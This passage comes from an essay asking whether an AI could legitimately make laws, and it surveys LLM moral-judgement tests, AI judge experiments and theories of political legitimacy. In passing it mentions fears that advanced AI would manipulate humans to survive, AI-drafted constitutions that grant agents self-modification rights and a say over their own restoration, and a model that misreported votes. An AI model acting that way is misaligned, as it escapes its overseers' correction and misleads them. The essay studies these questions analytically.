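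The leaning towards "no" is a defect on any view of morality, because it makes the advice depend on the wording. The preference for inaction is harder to classify. Cheung and colleagues call it a bias, but many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The models were also more altruistic than the participants in the conflicts with group interests, and readers have to decide whether that counts against the models. The same difficulty arises in footbridge cases, where people are less willing to push a man in front of a runaway trolley than to divert the trolley so that it kills someone. *A moral Turing test* found a similar difference in the answers of two GPT-3.5 models. A utilitarian would say that the models had failed an indifference test, while someone who thinks pushing is worse would say that they had responded to a relevant difference. Prewitt is therefore partly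 right about these checks too, because they give clear results only where everybody already agrees on what is irrelevant.

Cheung and colleagues also compared models before and after fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that the biases probably arise at that stage. If so, the biases are a practical objection to delegation, and better training might remove them.

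A judge also needs to notice the facts that do matter. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) argues that most tests use stories with the irrelevant details removed, whereas real decisions include them. It adds morally irrelevant details to cases and asks eight models to list the moral features. The added details changed how many features the models listed, but hardly changed the content of the lists. For instance, a model might split one concern about a patient's consent into two.

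That result is more encouraging than the earlier ones, and the paper presents it as grounds for optimism. But the method needs no human judges because it compares each model with itself. It can therefore show that noise does not distract a model, but not that the model's list was complete. If a model always overlooked the suffering of hens, with or without noise, the test would not detect the omission unless someone first claimed that hens belong on the list.

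### Whether the reasons are real

Some tests try to judge a system by its reasons instead of its verdicts. Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them for morally appropriate reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* summarises their worry as a "facsimile problem", in which a model might imitate the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Kilov and colleagues (2025) therefore score how well a model identifies, weighs and combines the relevant features of a case, using an ethicist's work for comparison, which still requires someone to choose the ethicist.

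Testers can check a system's reasons without agreeing on the right verdict. If a system says that parliament should ban cages because hens suffer in them, a tester can describe a cage in which hens do not suffer and ask again. The system might still favour a ban and give a further reason. But if it repeats the old reason, or gives a new one every time the tester removes the last, suffering probably did not produce the verdict. Voters who disagree about whether cages are cruel could all accept this test.

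### Judges and the letter of the law

Courts offer a firmer standard, because a statute or precedent often determines what the answer should be. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* explains that the case came from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The appeal had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

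Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The human judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model act more like the judges, but none worked.

The experiment measures rule-following. GPT-4o followed the rules better than the judges did, but Posner and Saran are not sure that it judged better. In a passage that US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes, they write that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because people can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad outcome. They also argue that the model decided as students do, so anyone who trusts professionals more than students should conclude that it was the worse judge.

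That argument is weaker than it looks, because the experiment cannot separate two possible effects of experience. It may teach judges when to bend a rule, but it may also make them more confident in their sympathies. Being likeable is not an obvious reason to show a war criminal mercy. When sympathy varies from judge to judge, it also helps to produce differences in rulings like those among American asylum judges.

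Newer models show the same pattern. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described a further experiment, on the technical question of which jurisdiction's law should govern a case. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes of fact or law, while the AI models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, applied the rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes. This test is unusual in measuring correctness, but it does so against rules that legislators and earlier courts had already laid down.

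Models do less well where the text of the law is unclear. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) found that models' interpretations of legal texts were unstable and poorly matched to human judgements. A model that ignores sympathy can also still be swayed by other things it should ignore. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified criminal cases, varying the order of the evidence for and against guilt and whether the model had to give a provisional verdict halfway through. The order clearly affected GPT-4o's decisions. GPT-5.2 showed similar but weaker effects, and better prompts did not reliably remove them from either model. Human judges are open to the same influences, so the finding is more a reason not to assume that models are impartial than a reason to prefer people. The improvement from GPT-4o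 to GPT-5.2 suggests that these effects may fade in later models.

In *Law Without Mind*, the legal scholar Joshua Davis (2018) gives a reason why success at following rules might not carry over to judgements about values. He imagines a program called Hercules that predicts legal outcomes better than any lawyer. Describing the law, or predicting how courts will read it, need not involve moral judgement. But someone who looks to the law for guidance on what she ought to do will find that it allows several readings, and choosing among them involves moral judgement. Davis thinks this may preserve a role for people, unless Hercules can also make moral judgements. A legislature gets even less guidance from the law than she does, because it is deciding what the rule should be.

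Posner doubts that AI will replace human judges soon, partly because the arguments a model gives may not be what produced its decision. This is the worry about facsimiles raised earlier. He also says of close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

### Forty constitutions

Ricaud and Galushko (2026) ran the experiment closest to lawmaking. In *Can AI agents make law?*, they had language models draft a constitution for an imaginary community of AI agents, a subject on which human law offers little to copy. They ran 40 sessions using six families of models. In each session, a single model played all the characters, including an Idealist, a Pragmatist, a Libertarian, a Communitarian and a Secretary who was supposed to be neutral. Half the sessions also had a "Hegemon", whose role was to oppose the others. The characters made proposals, debated them and voted, producing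 627 clauses in all.

Ricaud and Galushko measured how far each clause the models drafted lay from existing constitutions and digital-rights law, and then read the clauses as legal texts. This assessed the clauses' novelty and legal relevance, but the study makes no claim about whether any clause is right. All 40 drafts banned "digital slavery", and most contained familiar protections such as due process. Otherwise, the drafts' emphasis varied by model. The Z-AI family devoted half of its clauses to freedom of thought and expression, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-OSS. A people that asked an AI system for a constitution would therefore decide part of its content by choosing the supplier.

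The drafts were weakest on the questions that most needed careful thought from the agents. Of 49 clauses on agents modifying themselves, 41 made it a right, and none distinguished between learning from experience and rewriting one's own goals. Some clauses required an agent's consent before anyone restored it to an earlier version, but none specified whether that consent would bind the restored version. Even on terminating an agent, where the drafts could draw on a great deal of human law, 27 of 86 clauses required some form of fair procedure without specifying who would conduct it. Ricaud and Galushko acknowledge that the debate format may have left little room for such detail.

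The deliberation failed an indifference test. The software called on the characters in alphabetical order of their file names, so the Global Digital Rights Expert always spoke first. That character supplied 36 per cent of the clauses whose source the researchers could identify, compared with about 15 per cent for each of the other regular characters. The Secretary also misreported some votes. The Hegemon voted for everything in two of the six model families, but against 94 per cent of proposals in the Z-AI family. Its presence made no measurable difference to the themes of the final texts. One model played all the characters, so their votes lacked the independence that can make a majority of people more reliable than one person.

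Provisions concerning humans appeared in only 13 of the 40 sessions. This is weak evidence of indifference to people, because the instructions described humans as visitors to a world that AI agents owned, and the agents were not asked to provide for human rights. Ricaud and Galushko conclude that anyone who wants such a constitution to make its agents answerable to humans must say so in the instructions. Whoever writes the instructions then makes one of the most important value judgements in the constitution before the agents begin to debate.

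## Whether better laws would give an AI the right to make them

Moral judgement is difficult to test. Even if people had good evidence that an AI system would make better laws than their parliament, they would still have to ask whether it had legitimacy, the moral right to make and enforce binding decisions.

Popularity would not by itself give an AI the right to make laws. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman cites a 2021 survey by researchers at IE University in which 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was above 75 per cent among Chinese respondents, but 40 per cent among Americans and 31 per cent among Britons. If popularity were enough, an AI politician might have the right to rule in China but not in Britain, and could lose that right if public opinion changed.

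Governing well may not be enough to give an AI the right to make laws. A general who seizes power might run the hospitals better than the ministers he arrested, yet he may still lack the right to rule. Political philosophers have long disagreed about whether good results can give a government that right. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) criticises writers who call automated decision systems illegitimate without engaging with political philosophy.

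### The argument from results

Instrumentalists believe that they can. In their view, results alone justify a form of government, so democracy deserves support only as long as nothing else would work better. Applied to AI, the argument is short:

1. The best-justified form of government is the one that produces the best results.
2. An AI could produce better results than any government of people.
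3. So an AI could be the best-justified government.

If we imagine an ideal AI, we can grant the second step, so the conclusion depends on the first. The philosopher Richard Arneson defended that step in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003). He holds that when a democracy is legitimate, it is because it produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. Part of his case is that voting gives people power over one another. A man who votes to close a school, for example, exercises power over his neighbour's children. Arneson thinks nobody has a basic right to such power, and that people should have it only to the extent that this leads to the best results. Steven Wall has also defended instrumentalism, partly by criticising arguments that equality gives democracy a value apart from its results. Both were thinking of governments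 made up of people. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), says he is not sure that there are any pure instrumentalists, but the title of Arneson's article suggests that he is one.

Lechterman extends the view to machines by imagining an "algocrat", an AI that has read all digitised text and allowed for the biases in what people wrote and preserved. It knows what citizens want, but it decides for itself which of their preferences deserve weight and how to settle conflicts between them. It governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good, so it chooses the aims of policy as well as the means.

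Today's systems are biased and easy to hack, and some people fear that more advanced ones would manipulate humans in order to survive. Lechterman treats these as practical objections. Once engineers had overcome them, he argues, a consistent instrumentalist would have to regard handing political decisions to the algocrat as "a moral obligation". He doesn't recommend doing so, but argues that anyone troubled by the conclusion needs a better account of why democracy is valuable.

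Instrumentalists can still object to rule by an algocrat if the change itself would have bad effects. Citizens might riot. John Stuart Mill thought that taking part in public life teaches people to weigh interests other than their own, and if he was right, people under an algocrat might become more selfish. An ideal AI would take these effects into account, and might even advise citizens to keep their parliament. But instrumentalists have to weigh such harms against the benefits. If the algocrat's laws prevented enough deaths, a consistent instrumentalist would have to accept some loss of public spirit.

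### Better laws from the wrong source

Suppose officials from a neighbouring country secretly rewrite a nation's laws. The new laws are better, and nobody resents the change because nobody ever discovers it. Most people would still say the officials had no right to do it, but an instrumentalist would find it hard to explain why.

Danaher, who thinks that legitimacy depends on both results and procedures, raises a similar problem about courts. If only accurate verdicts mattered, cruelty to witnesses could be legitimate whenever it made verdicts more accurate. Danaher recognises that an instrumentalist can answer that the witness's suffering is itself a bad result. That answer doesn't help with the rewritten laws, because nobody suffers. The instrumentalist could also count the loss of self-government as a bad result, but would then be agreeing with opponents that it matters who makes the laws,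 whatever the laws are like.

Or he could insist that the officials did nothing wrong. He might say that foreigners who rewrite a country's laws usually do it for their own benefit, and that people's reaction to the example comes from knowing this. He could also ask his critics what they would say to a mother whose child survived only because of the new laws. The example doesn't refute him, though few people would agree that the officials did nothing wrong.

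Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines an AI called Landru that gathers data on what the whole population wants and designs policies that people generally agree are far better than their politicians'. He compares Landru to an assistant who orders new furniture without permission. The employer could rightly feel wronged, even if he would later have asked for exactly that furniture. Landru's laws might likewise be just what citizens would have chosen, but Slater thinks it also matters whether the citizens authorised them.

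### Knowing better and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund rejects an old argument for rule by the wise. In Danaher's version, some political decisions are better than others, by a standard that doesn't depend on how anyone reached them. Some people are better than others at recognising the better ones, so those people should rule. Estlund is willing to grant the premises but not the conclusion. His reply to the expert is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that her neighbour ought to drink less, but that doesn't entitle her to lock up his whisky.

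Estlund thinks that power over others must be justified in a way that everyone with a qualified point of view could accept. Crazy or vicious views are not qualified, so a murderer's dislike of the law against murder doesn't count. He thinks rule by university graduates would fail this test because a reasonable person could suspect that graduates share unidentified biases that do more harm than their education does good. Majority voting does not require anyone to accept that some citizens are wiser than others.

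An AI seems to avoid part of this objection, because an ideal AI would have no hidden biases. *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020) groups such worries under the label "technocrats are people, too". But Estlund's requirement concerns what people could accept from their own points of view, and an AI could be wise without their having to accept that it was. Suppose it legalises assisted dying. A Catholic who regards this as killing would take the decision as evidence that the AI's judgement is poor. Unless her view is crazy or vicious, a justification that starts from the AI's moral wisdom would not be acceptable to her, however wise the AI really is.

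A more modest justification might succeed. In his own case for democracy, Estlund argues that it can be expected to do better than chance at preventing war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide, which anyone with a qualified view would want a government to prevent. If an AI governed several countries for fifty years and they had fewer famines and epidemics than democracies did, its defenders could make the same argument. The Catholic might then accept its authority over grain reserves and vaccines but still deny that its success with famines is evidence of good judgement about assisted dying. She could object to democracy in the same way, but a majority can outvote her without claiming to be wiser than she is.

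Some people might also refuse to be ruled by anything that isn't human, however good its record. If theirs is a qualified point of view, no AI could meet Estlund's requirement, but if it is a prejudice, like refusing to obey a female president, it doesn't count. Estlund's requirement doesn't settle which it is, so anyone who uses the requirement against an ideal AI needs a separate argument that it matters whether a ruler is human.

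### Obeying for one's own reasons

Joseph Raz's theory of authority is more favourable to an AI. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that we normally show that one person has authority over another by showing that the second will act better on the reasons that already apply to her if she obeys than if she tries to follow those reasons directly. These reasons include moral ones. A fisherman, for example, has good reason to leave enough fish for next year and for other crews, but he cannot count the fish from his boat. If he will come closer to doing what he should by keeping to an official quota than by guessing, the quota has authority over him, even if he would have guessed a higher number.

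On this test, a government can have authority over one person and lack it over another. Raz gives the example of an expert pharmacologist, who may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety because she knows more about it than the government does. An ideal AI would know more than even the pharmacologist, so it would have authority over some people whom no human government could claim to guide.

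Raz made an exception for matters in which it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide well. Choosing whom to marry is an obvious case. An AI might be much better than people at predicting which marriages would be happy, but a woman who had to marry the man it chose would lose something even if she was happy with him. Raz's description of autonomy as "an ideal of self-creation or self-authorship", which Slater quotes, helps to explain that loss.

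This exception limits the content of laws more clearly than it limits who may make them. A law that leaves people free to marry whom they like is consistent with it whether a parliament or a machine enacts the law. No citizen decides taxes or fishing quotas for herself anyway, because her vote is one of millions and she has to obey if she loses. So the exception would reserve lawmaking for humans only if a people as a whole can have a reason to decide for itself, as a person does about marriage. Without such a reason, an ideal AI would have authority under Raz's test over much of what legislatures do.

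### Government that nobody understands

Danaher is more concerned that people will not understand how algorithms govern them. He uses "algocracy" broadly, for any system of government that algorithms organise, even if a human official still signs the decisions. He argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by limiting both.

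Danaher illustrates the problem with Amazon's warehouses. People have traditionally stored similar things together so that anyone could find them. In some of its warehouses, Amazon has used an algorithm that puts each item wherever there is space, so a kettle might sit next to a novel, and workers need the algorithm to plot a route to each item. They know that the purpose is efficiency, but no human could keep track of where everything is. Danaher fears that public decision-making could change in the same way, moving gradually from algorithms that people can follow to ones that nobody can.

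Danaher argues that respecting people as equals means letting them examine and criticise the factors that an algorithm relies on, though not necessarily every detail. He doesn't think it is enough to tell them the algorithm's purpose, as a tax authority might by saying that its algorithm picks out the people most likely to be evading tax. He sees three obstacles to such scrutiny. Companies and governments keep many algorithms secret. Machine-learning systems develop their own rules, which even programmers often can't interpret. And programmers build new algorithms on top of old ones, so a decision may come from many of them working together.

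However, Danaher doesn't think people should sabotage such systems. An algorithm can find tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and careful designers might make it less biased than the officials it replaces. He weighs the loss of understanding and participation against these benefits, so his argument is better read as describing a serious drawback of algocracy than as proof that it could never be justified.

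Christiano gives another reason for openness in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). He argues that because people disagree about justice, make mistakes and tend to favour themselves, institutions must treat citizens as equals in a way that the citizens can see. Other political theorists have applied this to officials who use machine learning. They argue that an official's decision must serve the legislature's aims, and that the official must have reasons connecting those aims to the particular case and make them available to the person affected. Even an accurate system can fail this test. If a job centre refuses to train a man because people with similar records rarely finish the course, it has not given him a reason based on the law and the facts of his own case.

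The test is harder to apply to lawmaking because a legislature has no higher legislature whose aims it serves. An AI that made the laws would have to show citizens directly that the laws treated them as equals.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, thinks that Danaher's argument is oversimplified. In his view, opacity undermines legitimacy only because opaque government leads to violations of obligations to the public and of the public's rights. For example, a minister who won't say why she closed a hospital fails in her duty to answer for the decision and leaves patients unable to contest it properly. Volkov argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to such obligations and rights in the relevant sense, so standards developed for human government apply to them with less force. He concludes that anyone who considers algocracy illegitimate will have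 to find new grounds for that view.

The state still owes the patients an explanation, even if Volkov is right that a machine owes them nothing. A council that hires a contractor to collect rubbish has to answer to residents when it isn't collected, and a government that installs an algorithm is in much the same position. His argument is harder to rebut if the AI has replaced the whole government, because then no official is left to owe anyone an explanation. Even then, the people who set up the AI might have wronged the public by leaving nobody to hold responsible.

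### An AI that explains itself

An ideal AI would explain its reasons as clearly as anyone could, but, as with its forecasts, people would not have time to check everything behind a complicated law. Sætra quotes Robbins as saying that requiring AI to be explicable makes using it redundant. That seems too strong, since people can often check an answer they could not have found, such as a crossword solution. The AI could also restrict itself to laws whose main reasons people can follow. Some of these laws would be worse than the best it could devise, and parliaments do not restrict themselves in this way, since they pass tax laws that hardly any voter understands.

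Such an AI would meet the demand for understanding, so opacity is largely a practical objection. But Danaher also requires participation, and people can read the reasons for a law without taking part in making it. The philosopher Seth Lazar makes a related demand, according to MINT's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*. He argues that knowledge of governing power must be widely available and that people must be able to challenge that power if necessary. A citizen who finds a mistake in the AI's reasons needs a way to get the law changed. With an ideal AI, she might only have to point out the mistake. That would not help a citizen who understood every reason and found no mistake, but still objected to having had no say.

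Slater argues that a community must know enough about a decision to authorise it, so he wants AI systems that can explain themselves. If he is right, an AI that explained a law perfectly and then enacted it without asking anyone would have made authorisation possible but would not have obtained it.

### The magical decision box

Sætra defends a more limited kind of rule by AI. He asks readers to imagine that a society finds a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give it goals and constraints, and it gives them policies. In rigorous tests, the box has clearly outperformed human experts without making any major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons. His argument for using an AI that worked as well as the box has three premises:

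1. People should evaluate policies by their society's fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what these are.
2. Governments should adopt the policies that do best on that evaluation.
3. In certain areas of science, engineering, and social and economic policy, AI is better than people at finding and carrying out such policies.

The third premise is a supposition about the near future, and Sætra did not think the AI of 2020 was good enough. His evidence that the premise might become true includes the AI Economist, a system that designed tax policies. These policies both raised productivity and reduced inequality, but only in a simulated economy.

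He then considers five objections. The first comes from Aristotle's idea that people are political animals who need full participation in politics to live well. Sætra replies that most people already take little part, and that some philosophers value leisure or economic freedom more highly. The second is that people won't regard a government as legitimate if they don't participate in it. He answers that everyone would be equally free to debate the values behind policy and equally excluded from working out the details. People could also help design the algorithms, as they did in WeBuildAI, a project for allocating food donations. But as he words it, this objection is about whether people would accept the government. Someone could agree that they would and still deny that it had the right to rule them.

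The third objection is that computers shouldn't make decisions that affect people's lives and wellbeing. Sætra points out that this would rule out self-driving cars and perhaps even automatic brake assistance. It would also rule out using AI in bail decisions, which many critics would be happy to give up. His reply defeats the objection as he states it, but not a narrower objection to machines making laws, because a person can consistently want help with braking but not with deciding whom to tax.

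The fourth objection is that AI is not transparent. Sætra replies that politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they don't understand, and that people could judge an AI by its results. He also calls AI transparent as long as nothing is hidden, even if it is hard to understand. This is not what Danaher means by "transparent", and it does little to help someone who wants to criticise a law. Danaher also denies that the opacity of present governments is a reason to accept more of it. Sætra answers that he is comparing AI with existing governments, not with an ideal one.

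The fifth objection is that nobody would clearly be accountable for the AI's decisions. Sætra suggests making its producers legally responsible or appointing a human council to supervise it. The council would need real expertise and the power to intervene. His defence depends on such control and on backup systems in case the AI fails. He notes that many machine-learning models had problems during the Covid-19 pandemic because their developers had trained them on normal behaviour. Companies build AI for profit, whereas the magical box has no maker whose interests it might serve.

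His other main condition is that people keep control of society's basic values and direction through a democratic process. This rules out Lechterman's algocrat and makes Sætra's proposal similar to Christiano's division between aims and means, so it shares the difficulty that people cannot state their aims completely in advance. The reason people must keep this control is also less clear than it first appears. Sætra assumes that technocrats, whether human or artificial, are not moral experts. If an AI were better than people at discovering a society's fundamental values, or at choosing good ones, wanting good policy would seem to be a reason to let it do that too. He says that democratic control of values might preserve participation and legitimacy, but these are reasons to give people a role that don't concern the quality of the policies. According to the University of Oslo, Sætra has since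 argued that people might need to develop new and stronger defences of human involvement in politics if it really is important.

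## Equality and self-government when the ruler is not a person

If an AI could choose values better than people do, anyone who still wanted people to make the laws would need a reason that did not depend on how good the laws were. Philosophers have offered two such reasons: that nobody should stand above anybody else, and that people should govern themselves. Both were traditionally arguments against kings and dictators, so it is unclear how far either applies to a ruler that is not a person.

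### Nobody above anybody else

The philosopher Niko Kolodny (2014), in *Rule Over None II*, denies that democracy is valuable because it gives people what they want or because it is a kind of self-government. He thinks its value comes from social equality, an idea he developed further in his book *The Pecking Order* (2023). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a complaint when others stand above them, as a higher caste stands above a lower one.
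2. One way to stand above people is to have more power over them than they have in return, unless something else about the relationship tempers the difference.
3. Whoever makes the laws has great power over everyone who must obey them.
4. So people have a complaint if some of them have more opportunity than others to influence the laws.

A king's subjects have this complaint even if he is kind and competent. Elections meet it by giving everyone an equal opportunity for influence.

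*Democracy and Social Equality* rejects the second step as it applies to politics. It uses a series of cases to argue that unequal political power is not itself a form of social inequality, although the two may occur together. For example, a town might let one engineer decide everything about its sewers without anyone treating him as a superior. If the essay is right, Kolodny's argument fails even as an objection to rule by a king.

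Even if Kolodny is right, his argument may not apply to machines, because it is about some people standing above others. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), a reply to critics, he writes that only "natural individuals" can be superior or inferior to one another. An AI system is not a natural individual, so on this view the citizens it governed would not be its inferiors.

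Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, turn this point into an argument for automation. They draw partly on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere with her whenever he pleased. Sparks and Jayaram think something similar is true of a pedestrian whom a police officer may search on "reasonable suspicion". Even if a democratic parliament passed the law and the officer is polite, the pedestrian depends on his will and has a reason to keep him in a good mood. An automated system has no moods or will of its own, so they conclude that people who care about freedom and equality have strong reasons to let machines replace the discretion of officials.

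They discuss systems that apply the law, such as traffic cameras and bail algorithms, but part of their case also covers systems that make it. They report Kolodny's distinction between "positive" procedures, in which everyone has some influence, and "merely equal" ones, in which nobody has any. A military draft lottery is merely equal, and in general Kolodny sees a reason to prefer such procedures, because no interest group can capture them. An AI legislature that no citizen could influence would also be merely equal, so an argument people usually give for democracy seems to allow them to abolish it.

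### The people behind the machine

The obvious reply is that the people who build, own or instruct the AI would stand above everyone else. If the law changes when a company's directors change the system's instructions, the directors are making the law. They are natural individuals, so Kolodny's argument applies to them directly. The content of the AI-written constitutions described earlier varied with the supplier and the instructions, which suggests how much power such people might have.

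Sparks and Jayaram give two answers to the charge that automated systems are just tools of human power. The first is that a system applies general rules that its makers settled in advance, so citizens know what to expect and don't have to seek anyone's favour in each case. A traffic camera does have this advantage over a traffic policeman. But a parliament already governs by general rules, so replacing it with an AI would add little benefit of this kind.

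Their second answer is that a system need not transmit its makers' will if the people's representatives install it, citizens can contest its decisions, and it gives weight only to factors that everyone can accept. A bank's loan algorithm would fail these conditions, while a public one could meet them. But when an AI only applies the law, an elected legislature can make sure that it does so. No such body would oversee an AI that had replaced the legislature, unless citizens kept an elected council to control it, and then the council would hold the final power over the laws.

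Suppose instead that no one controls the AI, because its builders wrote its instructions and then destroyed every means of changing them. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that some AI systems already act as centres of power in their own right, with effects that nobody can fully trace to any one human, though they do not claim that such systems are persons. If they are right, power without a person behind it is more than a thought experiment, and much of the reply to Sparks and Jayaram would not apply to it.

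The builders' neighbours would still have some complaint, because the builders had far more influence over the laws than they did, even if the builders have none now. Kolodny does not object to laws inherited from the dead, because living people have no continuing social relations with the dead. But the builders might still be alive and living next door. On this reasoning, the injustice would end only when the last builder died, which seems odd. Citizens could avoid the problem by agreeing on the instructions together, each with an equal say.

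The laws themselves could also put some people above others. Kolodny distinguishes having power over someone from having more power than they have. A man of low caste may have no individual master, yet every member of a higher caste has more power over the rest of society than he does. A law can also express unequal regard. Kolodny imagines a law that announces a harsher punishment for assaulting white people than for assaulting black people, although both punishments deter equally well. Such laws would be objectionable even if nobody controlled the machine that passed them, though an ideal AI would presumably not pass them.

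So an ideal AI that no one controlled, working from instructions that everyone had an equal part in writing, could satisfy Kolodny's argument, but that would not show that citizens had a duty to obey it. *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (Viehoff 2014) bases such a duty on equal procedures. On this view, citizens should obey a law because everyone had an equal say in it. Under the AI, they would be equal only in having no say in the laws, so disobeying would not override anyone's vote. They would need some other reason to obey, such as Raz's point that they would act better by following the AI than by relying on their own judgement.

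### Laws as the citizens' own doing

Lovett and Zuehl (2022), in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, think equality is only part of what makes democracy valuable. They imagine that a reliable deity creates an algorithm that produces perfectly just legislation when people enter the current state of society. They accept that there would be weighty reasons to adopt it in a society as unjust as their own, but they think something would still be lost. The loss cannot be one of equality, since everyone would be equally powerless. Nor do they think it is a matter of coercion, because in their view only agents can coerce people.

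They conclude that citizens would lose self-government, which they understand as a kind of authorship:

1. It is good for people to be the authors of their own lives, apart from whether their lives go well.
2. Laws shape a large part of the life that people share with their fellow citizens.
3. No citizen can be the sole author of the laws, but citizens can be joint authors if the laws express what they intend together.
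4. The laws express that intention only if it actually helps to bring them about.
5. The algorithm's laws do not come about in this way, so the citizens are not their authors, however just the laws are.

When a couple intend together to paint a house blue, each wants the two of them to do it, each has a plan for part of the work that fits with the other's plan, and each would do their part only if they expected the other to do theirs. Lovett and Zuehl apply this idea to American voters who, they suppose, backed Franklin Roosevelt in 1932 to create a system of social security together with other Democrats. If those votes helped create the system, the voters were its joint authors.

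Kolodny and others object that a single voter controls nothing, since the result would almost always have been the same without her. Lovett and Zuehl answer that authorship depends on how much the shared intention contributed, and an intention that millions of people share can contribute a great deal. This is convincing for people who campaigned for a pension over many years, but less so for someone who voted for a party out of habit and has never heard of most of the laws it passed. Lovett himself has argued that if voters are as ignorant, irrational and easily led as many political scientists believe, they get little of this value from democracy. An AI that replaced an actual parliament might therefore deprive people of much less self-government than the theory suggests. Kolodny also doubts that belonging to a self-governing polity is valuable at all.

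A related argument is that laws made by an AI would leave people alienated, even if the laws were good. Laws govern people's work, families and property, and if people cannot recognise the laws as their own doing, they experience them as something foreign, like the weather. On this view, people could not recognise an AI's laws as their own doing.

If alienation is a feeling, the objection depends on how people actually feel. Some might feel at home under an AI, and many already feel estranged from their parliaments. An AI could also make people feel at home by manipulating them, but that would not make the laws theirs. The argument is stronger if alienation means that people did not make the laws, whatever they feel. It then needs an account of what making laws together involves. Joint authorship is such an account, so the two arguments seem to succeed or fail together.

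### A constant loser, old laws and a perfect prediction

Lovett and Zuehl accept that a woman who has voted in every election for forty years and never been on the winning side has had relatively little self-government. But they point out that losers can still share in the broad character of policy. In Britain, people who disagree about whether to spend £190 billion or £200 billion on the National Health Service can still jointly intend that the service should exist. Most people who lose some votes also win others, and the laws they helped to pass stay in force afterwards.

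But if this woman belongs to a small religious minority and the majority rejects even the outlines of what she wants, she has little authorship to lose. An AI might protect her better than the majority ever has. She still has an equal vote in a parliamentary system and some hope of persuading people, but if she preferred the AI, telling her that she was giving up self-government would be a weak reply.

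Old laws are another test, because people obey many laws that nobody now alive voted for. Lovett and Zuehl compare their algorithm to a constitution that is very hard to amend. They think living people lose something when such a constitution binds them, even if it is a good one. But one could also argue that people who put up with such a constitution have no reason to refuse an AI's laws.

The comparison depends on whether the living can change the law. Parliament can repeal an ordinary statute from 1900 whenever it likes, so people who want to keep it can share an intention to keep it. If citizens could repeal an AI's laws by voting, those laws would resemble the old statute. Without that power, they would live under something like an entrenched constitution, except that it would cover every subject and keep growing.

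The hardest case is an AI that passes exactly the laws that the citizens would have passed. Lovett and Zuehl discuss a similar case, in which a lottery chooses the legislators. Its supporters might say that the legislators would pass whatever all citizens would support if better informed. Lovett and Zuehl reply that what people would have supported doesn't matter, because a law expresses people's will only if that will helped to cause it. If a couple planned to paint their house blue and a stranger did it first, they would have the house they wanted, but they would not have painted it.

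This reply works if the AI only calculates what wiser citizens would want. It is less clear whether it works if the AI starts from what they actually want. Suppose the AI reads people's letters, learns that most want a higher pension, and enacts one. Their wishes have then caused the law, perhaps more reliably than an election would have. Lovett and Zuehl say that some causal routes may not count, such as when a third party constantly arranges the world to fulfil people's shared intentions. But an elected representative also arranges things on other people's behalf.

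A better answer is that voters act to get the pension and rely on others to do the same, whereas people who wrote to their friends about money were not trying to change the law. If they knew that the AI read their letters, and they wrote in order to change the law, the letters would start to work like votes, and the writers could fairly claim to be joint authors of the pension. Self-government in this sense requires that citizens act together and that their actions make a difference, but it does not require a parliament. An AI that made such joint action unnecessary would take self-government away from citizens even if its predictions were perfect.

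### Six democratic values

People want more from democracy than equality and self-government. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2025) lists six values and uses them to assess projects that bring large language models into politics. The first three are valuable in themselves, and the other three for what they help to achieve. The paper is mainly about existing models, so the last column of the table applies its values to an ideal AI that makes the laws alone.

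| Value | What it requires | An ideal AI as sole lawmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Every citizen has an equal right to contribute to the control of political power | Fails, though it need not put one person above another |
| Authorisation | Citizens authorise those who act for them and hold them to account | Fails unless citizens keep some control |
| Participation | Citizens can exercise civic virtue by taking part in political life | Fails as far as lawmaking is concerned |
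| Conciliation | Opposing groups find compromises, and losers have clear reasons to accept defeat | Could succeed |
| Transformation | People change their political views by engaging with one another | Could succeed in part |
| Collective intelligence | Decisions improve by drawing on what many people know | Succeeds, at least in making good decisions |

Lazar and Manuali looked mainly at projects from the year or so after the release of GPT-4 in 2023. In some, language models summarised comments from the public or helped run discussions, and in others they predicted individual voters' preferences. Summaries could help governments listen to more people. But when researchers had models summarise comments on AI policy sent to a US government agency, the models often changed the meaning in subtle but significant ways. A summary can also leave out the few people who warn that a policy will seriously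 harm them.

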